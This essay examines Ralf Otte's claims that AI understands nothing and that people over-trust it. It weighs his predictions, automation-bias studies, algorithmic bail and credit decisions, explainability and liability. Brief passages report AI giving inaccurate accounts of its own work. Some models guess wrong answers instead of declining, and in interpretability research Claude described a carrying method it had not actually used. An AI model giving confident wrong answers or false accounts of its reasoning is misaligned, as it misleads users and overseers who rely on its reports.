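# Ralf Otte on misplaced trust in AI and its real dangers

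## Who is Ralf Otte, and why does he say that AI understands nothing?

Ralf Otte is a German engineer who teaches industrial automation and artificial intelligence at the Technische Hochschule Ulm, a university of applied sciences in southern Germany. He also writes popular books on AI. In them he warns readers about people and institutions that trust machines which, in his view, understand nothing. He also tells readers not to fear that a machine will outgrow humanity. He writes about what he calls software AI, which is all AI that runs as a program on a digital computer, from chess programs to driverless cars and today's language models.

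Otte writes about AI as an insider. According to the author's note in the third edition of his *Künstliche Intelligenz für Dummies* (2026), he did his doctorate on neural networks, programs in which many simple connected units adjust the strength of their connections to fit data. He went into industry in 1992, managed data mining at a large corporation for twelve years, ran industrial AI projects as managing director of a smaller company for more than ten years, and has taught in Ulm since 2015. He published the first edition of the textbook in May 2019 and the third, with a new chapter on language models, in February 2026. He also published two books for general readers in 2021, *Allgemeinbildung Künstliche Intelligenz* and *Maschinenbewusstsein* ("Machine Consciousness"), and *KI-Illusion und Wirklichkeit* ("AI Illusion and Reality") in 2024.

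### Five levels, and the difference between simulation and original

In *Maschinenbewusstsein* Otte looks for a minimal definition of intelligence that an engineer could build to. He proposes that an artificially intelligent system draws logically correct conclusions, makes its own model of its surroundings, and corrects that model after a mistake. He then sorts intelligence into five levels.

| Level | What the system can do | Otte's examples in 2021 |
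|---|---|---|
| I1, adequate | React suitably to signals from its surroundings | Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| I2, learning | Acquire new knowledge by itself | The Go program AlphaGo, Siri, Alexa, translation programs, self-driving software |
| I3, creative | Produce knowledge beyond formal deduction and induction | Programs that compose music or paint, which in his view only simulate creativity |
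| I4, conscious | Perceive and understand consciously | None |
| I5, self-conscious | Grasp the concept of an "I" | None, and none likely this century |

Otte put the AI of 2021 firmly on the first two levels and granted it only "pseudo-creativity" on the third. The program behind the computer-made portrait *Edmond de Belamy*, which sold for more than 400,000 dollars, had first been trained on many earlier pictures. He argues that mixing known material into something new is interpolation, while real creativity means entering wholly new territory. In his October 2023 essay in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, an issue of the German politics and history journal APuZ, he renamed level 3 "cognitive", because systems at that level combine deduction with learning, and placed ChatGPT there. He also added three levels for feeling and will, which he reserves for living things. The 2026 textbook keeps all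 eight levels and still places language models on level 3.

Otte's scale grades systems on what they do up to level 3 and on what they experience from level 4. A machine could therefore keep improving at every task and never get past level 3, which helps explain why five years of rapid progress have moved AI so little on the scale.

This view rests on his distinction between simulation and original. He uses "simulation" to mean producing the outward results of thinking, seeing or feeling without actually thinking, seeing or feeling. On his account, Siri recognises a pattern in the sound of a voice and jumps to the matching part of a program without understanding any of it. Language models work differently, computing each next word from learned weights, but he says they understand nothing either. He concedes that in most applications nobody needs to care whether a result comes from real or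 simulated intelligence. People do care in other situations, such as when a partner says "I love you" and they want it to be true.

A simulated storm leaves the ground dry, but a simulated addition is an addition, so a simulation is not always less than the original. Otte himself treats some thinking as being like addition. In the introduction to *Maschinenbewusstsein*, he grants that AI can think and learn if those words mean mathematical procedures, but two pages later he regrets that politicians and company heads believe AI can really think and learn. In his lecture *Kann KI ein Bewusstsein haben?*, given in Jena in December 2023, he called all of it simulation. The distinction between simulation and original therefore cannot by itself settle whether understanding is more like the storm or the addition. Otte needs a further argument for that, and he has two, one from the limits of mathematics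 and one from the gap between symbols and their meaning.

### The argument from mathematics

Otte starts from the premise that computers run only algorithms, which come down to mathematics and logic. He sharpened the contrast with people in February 2025, arguing that learning changes the physical structure of a person's brain, while an AI's learning changes only the relations between the contents of registers and leaves the computer's physical structure as it was. He concludes that software AI must obey the laws of mathematics while biological intelligence need not, so the limits of mathematics are the ultimate limits of any AI.

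This is fair as a statement about computers, but the contrast with brains is much shakier. A number in a register is a pattern of electric charge, so a computer also changes physically when it learns, though less visibly than a brain that grows new connections. If physical laws govern neurons, and a computer can calculate what those laws imply as precisely as anyone needs, then the limits of computation also apply to the behaviour of living brains. To avoid that conclusion, one has to hold that something in the brain cannot be computed, as the physicist Roger Penrose does. Otte names Penrose as one of his forerunners and also looks to quantum physics for the difference between brains and computers, but nobody has confirmed that brains work this way.

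The limit Otte cites most often is the incompleteness theorem, which the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. It applies to any formal system F (a set of axioms and rules of inference whose proofs a machine could check) that is consistent, meaning it never proves both a statement and its negation, and strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Gödel gave every formula and every proof in F a code number. The claim "x is the number of a proof of the formula with number y" then becomes a claim about numbers, which F can express. He could then construct a sentence G that amounts to "the formula with number g has no proof in F", where g is the number of G itself. Otte paraphrases G as "I am not provable".

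Suppose F proved G. F could then verify that proof, so it would also prove that G has a proof, which is the negation of G. That would make F inconsistent, against the assumption. So a consistent F does not prove G, and since that is what G means, G is true. No matter how many axioms we add, the larger system has a new sentence of the same kind, as long as a machine can still check its proofs.

In a podcast conversation of September 2020, which Wendland, Lahn and Vetter (2021) published as *In der heutigen KI ist kein Geist* ("There is no mind in today's AI"), Otte argues that no algorithmic system can match a human being. He reasons that there are infinitely more truths than provable ones. In his view, everything on a machine is provable, since otherwise nobody could implement it, whereas people can deal with truths that have no proof.

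The philosopher John Lucas made the classic version of this argument in 1961, and Penrose revived it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). Lucas argued that if your mathematical ability were equal to some formal system F, you could see that F's sentence G is true even though F cannot prove it, so you cannot be F. Most logicians reject this for a reason that the philosopher Hilary Putnam had already given in 1960. The argument shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional too. To conclude that G is true, a person must know that F is consistent, and nobody knows this about a system complicated enough to reproduce a human mathematician. People have been wrong about much simpler systems. For example, Gottlob Frege trusted the system on which he meant to found arithmetic until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it in 1902.

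Penrose answered in a later book that mathematicians can know that their own considered methods are sound. David Chalmers replied in 1995 that this assumption leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not mathematicians are machines. Gödel concluded from his theorem only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that no human mind can ever solve. Otte asserts the first possibility, but the theorem rules out neither.

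Otte's own version has a further weakness because it claims that everything on a machine is provable. One can prove that a given program produces a given output from a given input, but this doesn't show that what the output says is true or provable. A language model, like a person, can produce a guess, a falsehood or a truth that no one can prove. Alan Turing made this point in 1947 when he argued that theorems like Gödel's constrain machines that never make mistakes, and that nobody expects an intelligent being to be infallible.

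In the 2026 textbook Otte writes that algorithmic AI can never overcome, by itself, certain problems with the complexity of second-order predicate logic, a logic that generalises over properties as well as things. He concludes that this makes it unsuitable in principle for full self-driving and automated court verdicts. The premise has some merit, because no algorithm can list all the valid sentences of that logic. But no one has shown that a person can list them either, and a result of this type rules out only a procedure that is right in every possible case. A driver only has to be right often enough, and whether a machine is has to be judged from accident statistics.

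### The argument from symbols

In his Jena lecture, Otte lists six "insurmountable" limits of software AI. The first, under the heading "paradox of syntax and semantics", is his claim that AI does not understand what it does, and Gödel comes second. Syntax is the form of symbols and the rules for manipulating them, and semantics is what they mean.

The best-known argument for this gap is the Chinese room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980 and that Otte's textbook also covers. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People pass him questions in Chinese through a slot. He looks up the shapes, copies out the ones the rules prescribe and passes them back. To the people outside, the answers read like a native speaker's, but the man understands neither the questions nor the answers. Since he does everything a computer does when it runs a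 program, Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

Some of Searle's critics said that the man is only a part, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system of man, rules and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, so that the whole system would be inside him, and he would still not know what a single character means. Critics replied that a program good enough to converse would be too vast for anyone to carry out by hand, and that intuitions about what such a person would understand are poor evidence. Others imagined a program that reproduces, neuron by neuron, what happens in a Chinese speaker's brain. Anyone who denies that this program understands Chinese has to explain what real neurons contribute beyond their pattern of activity. Searle's answer was the causal powers of the biological brain. Otte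 also thinks that the material matters, although he would accept special hardware. Philosophers have not resolved the dispute, but Otte treats one side as established when he uses the word "insurmountable".

He does give a reason in the opening chapter of the new textbook, Otte (2026), *Einführung in die Thematik*. He writes that expecting consciousness to emerge as computers grow more complicated is like putting organic molecules into a glass of water, stirring, and waiting for life. This works as an objection to the view that complexity alone is enough. It is weaker against opponents who think consciousness depends on the right organisation, because life presumably did come from molecules once they were organised in the right way.

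Another reply to Searle, which bears directly on Otte's predictions, is that putting the program into a robot with cameras and motors would connect its symbols to things in the world instead of only to other symbols. A driverless car is such a robot, but Otte denies that it has this connection. He told Wendland that camera data end up as zeros and ones in the car's memory and stay there, while a human being sees objects out where they are. He had written a study for a large carmaker and informed the company that its cars drove "completely blind" and would never be fully autonomous with this technology, a prediction that can be tested on the road.

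### What he predicted, and what happened

In *Maschinenbewusstsein*, Otte forecasts that today's software AI will never drive fully autonomously, perform surgery alone, recognise the meaning of its data analysis, or be able to talk with a person about a shared visit to the cinema. He also forecasts that even in ten years there will be no fully autonomous series-production cars that can find their way through unknown terrain, even if a country spends hundreds of billions of euros on them. In February 2025 he added that worldwide autonomous driving will never become reality, that no robot will fetch anyone a coffee at home even in fifty years, and that mathematical AI cannot develop itself further.

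The cinema forecast failed first. Chatbots talk about films, help to choose one and argue about the ending. In December 2023, a year after ChatGPT came out, Otte still listed small talk and talk about films among the things at which AI is "dumber" than people. By 2026 he credited current AI in his textbook with intelligent chatbots that speak with us in natural language. One could rescue the forecast by stressing the word "shared", since a program has not been to the cinema with anyone, but the forecast would then only restate that machines have no experiences and would predict nothing about conversation.

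Whether Otte's prediction about driving holds depends largely on what "fully" means. Waymo, an American company, opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, before the book appeared. Fortune (November 2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, reported more than half a million rides a week. It also reported Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. So either software can see in whatever sense driving requires, or driving does not require seeing in Otte's sense. Either way, his reason for the prediction was wrong.

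Fortune also reports an incident of the kind Otte would point to. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says that no collisions or injuries resulted, then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. Its taxis also drive only in areas that the company has prepared in advance, and they are not for sale, so Otte's forecast about production cars in unknown terrain remains open until 2031. His forecast that cars will never drive autonomously worldwide is also open, and it can be disproved but not confirmed because it has no end date. On an ntv podcast, however, he gave a horizon of fifty years, according to Aussiedlerbote's *We will not drive fully autonomously*. His forecasts about surgery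 and coffee also remain open.

Recent events count most strongly against Otte's claims about creativity. In APuZ he wrote that no fully autonomous AI had yet created anything really new that also worked. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct a day later, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with further computer checks (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized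 Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Alpöge had guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Otte can therefore still argue that the AI was not "fully autonomous", but his account of pseudo-creativity is much harder to defend, because the conjecture had been open since 1859 and the training data held no proof of it to imitate. He could answer that the new proof only recombines known steps of reasoning, but human proofs are largely built that way too.

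The remaining claim is that AI cannot develop itself on its own. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, and a fixed coding agent ran them. It used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts, and that efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. People still chose the problems and built the set-up, so the result does not quite refute the claim. But the claim has lost most of its value as reassurance, because a tool that chooses experiments more efficiently than human experts can speed up work on its own successors, whether or not anyone considers it a subject.

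None of this shows by itself that the machines understand, because two systems can give the same answers for different reasons. In principle a gigantic table of stored replies could carry on a conversation, and few people would say that the table understands. Otte is right that results alone cannot prove an inner life. But if a system's successes are no evidence that it understands, its failures are no evidence that it doesn't, and Otte relies heavily on failures, above all on the errors that learning systems make outside the range of their training data.

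Whether AI understands anything depends on what "understanding" means. If it means using information correctly in new situations, drawing consequences and noticing mistakes, then performance on unfamiliar problems is the best evidence there is, and the Riemann proof counts for a good deal, even though Alpöge guided the approach. If it means consciously experiencing meaning, then neither proofs nor taxi rides can settle the question, so they don't refute Otte's denial. But he was wrong to base his forecasts about driving and conversation on the premise that machines without consciousness could not do these things, since machines he does not consider conscious now do them.

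## Why does he think people trust AI too much?

Otte thinks people trust AI too much because they misinterpret its results, crediting the machine with whatever a person would need to produce them. He does praise the technology in the introduction to *Maschinenbewusstsein*, where he calls its methods clever and its results convincing, and predicts a golden future for them in data analysis.

### From imitation to misplaced reliance

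If you ask a voice assistant such as Siri or Alexa to call a friend and it places the call, you have no practical reason to wonder whether it understood you. So people shorten "it simulates intelligence" to "it is intelligent". Objecting to this shorthand used to seem pedantic, but Otte blames the media's use of it for leading politicians and company heads to believe that AI really thinks.

His main example is Sophia, a robot with a lifelike face to which Saudi Arabia granted citizenship in 2017. Otte calls this a funny marketing gag and says that anyone who sees more in it has been misled. To him, Sophia is a machine like a learning fridge, but with a pleasant silicone face. In *Einführung in die Thematik*, he recalls that Germany's former chancellor shook a robot's hand at almost every trade fair, and asks whether the present chancellor would shake hands with a fridge or with the gearbox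 of his car.

A handshake is harmless, but people with budgets and authority act on the same belief. Otte argues that if everyone knew that AI only evaluates data, no manager would believe the promise that fully autonomous cars will soon drive through Germany, and the European Commission would not discuss personality rights for robots. He adds that the big technology companies encourage the confusion, partly because it could help them avoid liability.

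These two examples support him less than he thinks. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", so that they could answer for damage they cause. The law already treats companies as persons without anyone having to believe that they have minds. Many of the managers got the date wrong, but driverless taxis now carry passengers in American cities.

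In *Allgemeinbildung Künstliche Intelligenz* (2021), Otte gives a simpler explanation, which is that AI is easy to use, so more and more laypeople use it without suspecting how badly it can err. He expects this to produce masses of false results, which he calls "fake science", and possibly enormous harm to people. Another reason he gives is that neural networks find only statistical relationships, never causal ones, and companies rarely pay for the extra work of checking whether a relationship is causal.

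Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015) gave a good example in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. A program trained on hospital records predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the program to decide whom to send home would have discharged the patients who most needed that treatment. People can make this error without believing that the program has a mind, if they treat a correct pattern as a sufficient reason to act.

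Frank Jäkel, another German academic, shares Otte's broader diagnosis. According to TU Darmstadt's *New book on AI capabilities by Frank Jäkel* (2025), he thinks we ascribe human intelligence to machines too quickly and so overlook the real opportunities and risks.

### Wrong answers outside the training range

In his Jena lecture of December 2023, Otte called the naive belief that software AI is infallible dangerous, because learning systems "mostly" answer wrongly when they extrapolate beyond the range of the data they learned from. On an earlier slide he had written "very often" instead of "mostly".

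Suppose a program has to learn a car's braking distance from three measurements. German driving schools teach a rule of thumb: divide the speed in km/h by ten and square the result to get the distance in metres. At 30, 40 and 50 km/h this gives 9, 16 and 25 metres. The straight line that fits these points best is

distance = 0.8 × speed − 15.3

The line misses each point by less than 70 centimetres and accounts for 99.5 per cent of the variation in the data. At 45 km/h, which is not in the data but is within their range, it is off by less than half a metre. At 130 km/h it gives 89 metres instead of the rule's 169, and at 10 km/h it gives minus 7 metres. Anyone would notice a negative braking distance, but 89 metres looks as plausible as the correct answers, and a driver who relied on it would hit the obstacle.

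Otte likes to cite a 1989 mathematical result that neural networks can approximate any continuous relationship as closely as one wants. The result guarantees a good fit only within a bounded range of inputs, and outside that range the network's output could be anything. Even within the range, the theorem shows only that a suitable network exists, not that training will find it.

Extrapolation is a real weakness, but "mostly wrong" is too strong as a general claim. If a program fits a multiple of the squared speed to the same three points, instead of a line, it finds the exact rule and is also right at 130 km/h. How well a system extrapolates depends on whether it has picked up the rule that produces the data.

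The argument also depends on what counts as "outside" the training data, which is obvious with one variable but less so with many. Suppose there are 100 training examples, each described by 1,000 independent measurements. A new example has a 99/101 chance, or about 98 per cent, of falling between the lowest and highest training values on any single measurement, but only about a one in 500 million chance of doing so on all 1,000. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) that learning systems therefore extrapolate almost all the time, and they found this in standard image collections too. Yet programs that recognise images are usually right. If "extrapolation" refers only to cases in which the learned patterns no longer hold, Otte's claim becomes true by definition and is no longer a reason for distrust. Whether a particular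 system's patterns hold for new data is then an empirical question.

Otte made the claim about systems on level 2 of his scale, and he puts language models on level 3. But language models are also neural networks that learn from data, so one can ask how they respond to questions beyond their knowledge. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with its AA-Omniscience test. It takes the questions that a model did not answer correctly and calculates the share on which the model guessed instead of responding that it did not know. The firm calls this share the hallucination rate.

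| Model | Share of such questions on which it guessed | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% | November 2026 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% | October 2026 |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% | October 2026 |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | October 2026 |

Artificial Analysis published the OpenAI figure in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) and the others in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026). The rates measure how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of staying silent when it cannot answer correctly, not what share of all its answers are false. Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 out of 100 questions. The model with the 59 per cent rate also gives about 24 wrong answers and stays silent on 16 questions, so more than a quarter of its answers are wrong.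 The model with the 4 per cent rate gives only one or two wrong answers, so about 97 per cent of its answers are right. A user can therefore rely on the second model's answers far more often, even though both models answer the same number of questions correctly.

"Mostly wrong" therefore describes GPT-6.2 Astra when it lacks the right answer, but not the Gemini models, which mostly decline to answer. All four are language models, so frequent guessing cannot be an unavoidable property of the technology. The test leaves out every question that a model got right, so it cannot show how often models succeed on unfamiliar problems. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that they sometimes do. But mathematicians did not have to trust Claude on that proof, because a computer checked every line of it, and few chatbot users have a check like that.

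### How much do people rely on it?

Otte supports his claims about trust with anecdotes, but researchers have now run experiments on it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave gave 1,372 people puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Some participants could consult a chatbot, and the researchers secretly controlled whether it answered correctly. In the first of three experiments, correct AI answers raised accuracy by 25 percentage points compared with having no AI, and false ones lowered it by 15. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it had misled them. False AI answers still lowered accuracy in a later experiment, where the researchers paid for correct answers and told people how they had done.

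Expertise doesn't reliably protect people either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and judging its output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with the option of consulting ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. Many of these doctors followed the errors despite their training. They scored 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for the others, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors did no harm in the other three cases, the gap in the affected cases was about 28 points. The trial was small, and it compared bad advice with good advice, so we can't tell how the doctors would have done without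 AI.

Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the consultancy KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). Only 46 per cent were willing to trust AI systems. Yet 66 per cent of the employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without checking it, and 56 per cent said they had made mistakes in their work because of it. These figures are self-reported, so the true ones may differ, but they suggest that the belief in AI's infallibility, which Otte attacked in Jena, is less common than the behaviour that worries him. People can distrust AI in general and still not check its output, because checking takes time.

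People also sometimes trust AI too little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) had 50 American doctors work through difficult cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those who could not scored 74, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Some of this gap probably reflects the researchers' skill in writing instructions for the model, but the doctors with access still missed most of the possible benefit. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that radiologists on average gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement, and that AI assistance did not make them more accurate overall.

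So "people trust AI too much" is too simple, and telling everyone to trust it less would make some decisions worse. One needs to know how much trust a given use deserves. Let p be the probability that an answer is right, G what you gain by accepting a right answer, and L what you lose by accepting a wrong one. Accepting answers unchecked is worthwhile if p × G is greater than (1 − p) × L, which means

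p > L / (G + L)

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, G was 25 points and L was 15, so the chatbot helped on balance if it was right more than 37.5 per cent of the time. A clerk who saves ten minutes with each correct AI answer but needs five hours to repair the damage from a wrong one would need the AI to be right more than 300/310, or about 97 per cent, of the time. A system that is right 95 per cent of the time would therefore be very useful for the experiment's puzzles, but the clerk would be trusting it too much by relying on it.

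Understanding plays no part in this calculation. A pocket calculator understands nothing, yet its sums deserve nearly complete trust, while a doctor who understands medicine can still be wrong often enough that a patient should get a second opinion. People also overtrust devices that nobody thinks have minds. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick showed this in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), an experiment with a simulated flight task. People with a warning system missed more of the events it failed to report than people without one did.

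Otte could therefore drop his most contested claim, that software AI can never understand, and keep his warning. The warning would even be stronger, since readers who think language models do understand something have just as much reason to check their answers. His account of imitation still helps explain why people misjudge reliability. When a colleague explains a contract fluently, we can usually assume they have read it. With a chatbot, that assumption may be wrong, whatever goes on inside the machine.

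### Is overtrust his main danger?

Otte has emphasized different dangers at different times. In the introduction to *Maschinenbewusstsein*, he blames the false interpretation of AI for the hype and for many misguided applications, but he sees the greatest danger in joining machines with human cells, preferably brain cells. He writes that this could become the greatest harm AI researchers ever do to society. In his other 2021 book, he tells readers that they need not fear this AI but should fear its owners. In Jena in 2023, he singled out the belief that AI is infallible as dangerous, and also listed excessive surveillance and the risks of adding biological cells to machines. In February 2025, he warned above all of a coming merger of AI and power. He expected most of the promises about AI to fail, but the surveillance and wrong decisions to remain.

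Otte names different dangers partly because he is talking about different times. Overtrust and surveillance are dangers of today's AI, while the joining of machines with cells is the worst he can imagine for later. He regards software AI as a tool without a will, so in every version he sees the danger in the people who believe in it, own it or build something worse.

Too much trust in AI explains how a faulty tool gains authority over people's lives, but not all of Otte's fears. A government can want to watch its citizens with AI without overestimating the technology, and accurate surveillance may be worse for them than inaccurate surveillance. The danger of joining machines with brain cells doesn't depend on anyone overestimating a chatbot either.

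His view that people trust AI too much is also in tension with what he expects of the public. In February 2025 he was fairly relaxed about AI-made fake news because he expected the next generation to learn not to trust information from strangers and to return to sources it knows. If so, people can presumably learn not to trust chatbots either, and overtrust should fade. That may happen among people who choose for themselves whether to use AI. But loan applicants can't protect themselves this way when a bank uses AI to assess them, because the bank decides how far to trust the system.

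## Which decisions does he want kept from AI, and who answers for errors?

Otte wants AI kept out of decisions about loan applicants and others who cannot choose how far to trust a system. In the 2020 conversation that Wendland and colleagues published, he rejected AI wherever it directly affects a person, for example where it decides whether someone goes to prison or gets an operation. He called it inhuman to leave such decisions to an algorithm, and added that he was saying this as an AI man.

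Otte presumably means this to cover only decisions about people, in which someone's freedom, health or money depends on how a system classifies them. Credit checks are one example, and he named them among the uses of AI that frighten him. Taken literally, the restriction would also forbid a driverless car from braking for a child, because that directly affects the child. Yet in the same conversation he saw nothing wrong with AI that drives cars better or helps old people.

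### The reason he gives

Otte directs his rule against "AI technocrats" who, he says, would like to be rid of feelings and settle everything by logic and chains of proof. He objects that they have not read Gödel. He concludes that only people may decide about people, because more is true than anyone can prove.

But a program that estimates whether a defendant will flee calculates how often similar defendants fled in the past, which doesn't involve proving anything. Judges don't prove their verdicts in Gödel's sense either. They convict when no reasonable doubt remains, and a doctor who recommends an operation is less certain still. If the gap between truth and proof disqualified the program, it would also disqualify the judge and the doctor.

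Otte could have found a better reason in Aristotle, who pointed out that laws are general and cases are particular, so someone has to correct the law when its wording would cause an injustice its makers did not foresee. A program trained on past cases can fail in the same way with a defendant who resembles none of them. People who may lose their freedom should also be able to put their case to someone whom they can persuade and who has to answer for the outcome. This would hold even if the machine made fewer mistakes than the judge, which is a real possibility. The German constitution entrusts judgments to judges and guarantees everyone a hearing in court.

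### When the algorithm makes fewer mistakes

Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jure Leskovec and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, using the records of more than 750,000 defendants in New York City. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Under New York law, judges were supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant would not come back to court. The researchers trained a program to predict that risk.

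Comparing the program with the judges is hard because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers therefore relied on differences in strictness between judges, to whom defendants are assigned largely by chance. If a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80, the program can pick ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. The records show how all 90 behaved, so the researchers can count the missed court dates among the remaining 80 and compare them with those of the strict judge's 80. They found that the program's choices led to fewer missed court dates than the strict judges' choices.

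The researchers estimated that courts following the program could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7 per cent while jailing the same number of people, or jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no increase in missed dates. The judges had released almost half of the defendants the program placed in the riskiest 1 per cent, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

This was a simulation, and judges may have had good reasons that the records do not show. But if the estimate is roughly right, Otte's rule would keep people in jail for no good reason. A judge could look at the prediction and still make the decision, but when Kentucky required this, the number of people released rose only slightly and judges drifted back to their old habits, as Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018).

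In medicine, a formula already does something very close to what Otte rejects. Eurotransplant, which allocates donor organs in Germany and seven other countries, ranks most patients waiting for a liver by a score that uses a few blood values to estimate how likely they are to die soon without a transplant. Doctors can turn down an organ, but the formula largely determines who is offered it. In 2012 it emerged that doctors at several German hospitals had reported false data to move their own patients up the list. That injustice was caused by people getting around the formula, not by the formula itself.

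So "only people may decide about people" is too strong as a rule for preventing errors. It makes more sense as a demand that a person be able to hear an objection and change the result, which requires that people can find out how the result came about.

### Can anyone find out why?

In the podcast, Otte said that one can in principle trace how a deep learning system, which uses a neural network with many layers, reached its decision, however laborious that is. He thinks only a self-conscious machine would produce results that nobody could trace to a line of its program, and that people's decisions are untraceable in the same way. Yet he wants the most serious decisions left to a human judge. A judge's decision can still be reviewed, because the judge gives written reasons that a higher court can examine without tracing what happened in the judge's brain.

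In *Maschinenbewusstsein*, Otte presents explainability as a feature of a third wave of AI that merges reasoning with learning, and gives IBM's Watson as his example. He writes in *Allgemeinbildung Künstliche Intelligenz* that neural networks find only statistical relationships. If so, even a perfect trace of a decision would show which pattern the system had used, but not whether the pattern was a good reason to refuse someone a loan.

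Otte is right that a trace exists. A neural network multiplies and adds numbers, and anyone with the stored numbers and the same input can repeat every step. But if a driverless car fails to stop at a stop sign, Becker-Asano told the Humboldt Foundation (2022), one could take a snapshot of the network at that moment and "all you discover is a load of data". A volume edited by Klimczak and Petersen likewise describes deep learning decisions as opaque to people and legally troublesome. Otte's trace records the calculation, but his critics are talking about a reason that a person can understand and dispute.

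A phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract for ten euros a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that European law entitled her to an intelligible explanation of how her data had influenced the result, and that a complex formula was not enough.

Interpretability researchers try to explain why a model did what the record shows. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Anthropic's researchers followed Claude as it added 36 and 59. One pathway in the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had found the answer, Claude described the school method of carrying the one. A model's account of its own reasoning can therefore be false, so asking a chatbot to explain a decision may not reveal the real reason. The researchers' method also captured only a fraction of the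 computation, and people needed hours to understand the result for even a short prompt.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that they had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to narrower problems on which they could measure progress. As of 2026, researchers can sometimes find out why a large model did something, but nobody can fully explain any given answer on request, so the explanations Otte considers possible "in principle" are still far from usable in court.

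One can also avoid the problem by using a simple model. Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that such models often do just as well. Her example is a rule for predicting rearrest that uses only age, sex and the number of earlier offences, and fits into a few lines. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use and whose maker keeps its workings secret. A defendant can read the short rule and object to it, for example to the use of sex.

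### Who pays for a machine's mistake?

In *Maschinenbewusstsein*, Otte suspects that talk of machines with a will is meant to help companies escape liability. Today a victim's family can sue Tesla when one of its cars kills someone while driving itself. If the public came to believe that AI is intelligent and will soon have a will, he argues, people could blame and "punish" the AI instead of the company.

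Air Canada tried something like this after its chatbot gave a customer false information about a discount for bereaved travellers. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal called this a remarkable submission and, in February 2024, ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars.

But believing that a machine has a will would not be enough to shift the blame to it. A dog has a will, and German law still makes its keeper pay when it bites someone. A law that made the machine a legal person with limited assets of its own would shift the blame. When the European Parliament suggested this in 2017, more than 150 experts opposed it in an open letter, partly because they thought, as Otte does, that it overrated what robots could do.

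Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant (2017) argued in *Of, for, and by the people* that companies could use legal personhood for robots to shield themselves from liability. This objection doesn't depend on what machines understand. If a manufacturer gave each robot 25,000 euros, the minimum capital of a German limited company, the victims of a million-euro accident would get only that amount. The Parliament dropped the idea of robot personhood in 2020 and declared that AI systems have neither legal personality nor a human conscience.

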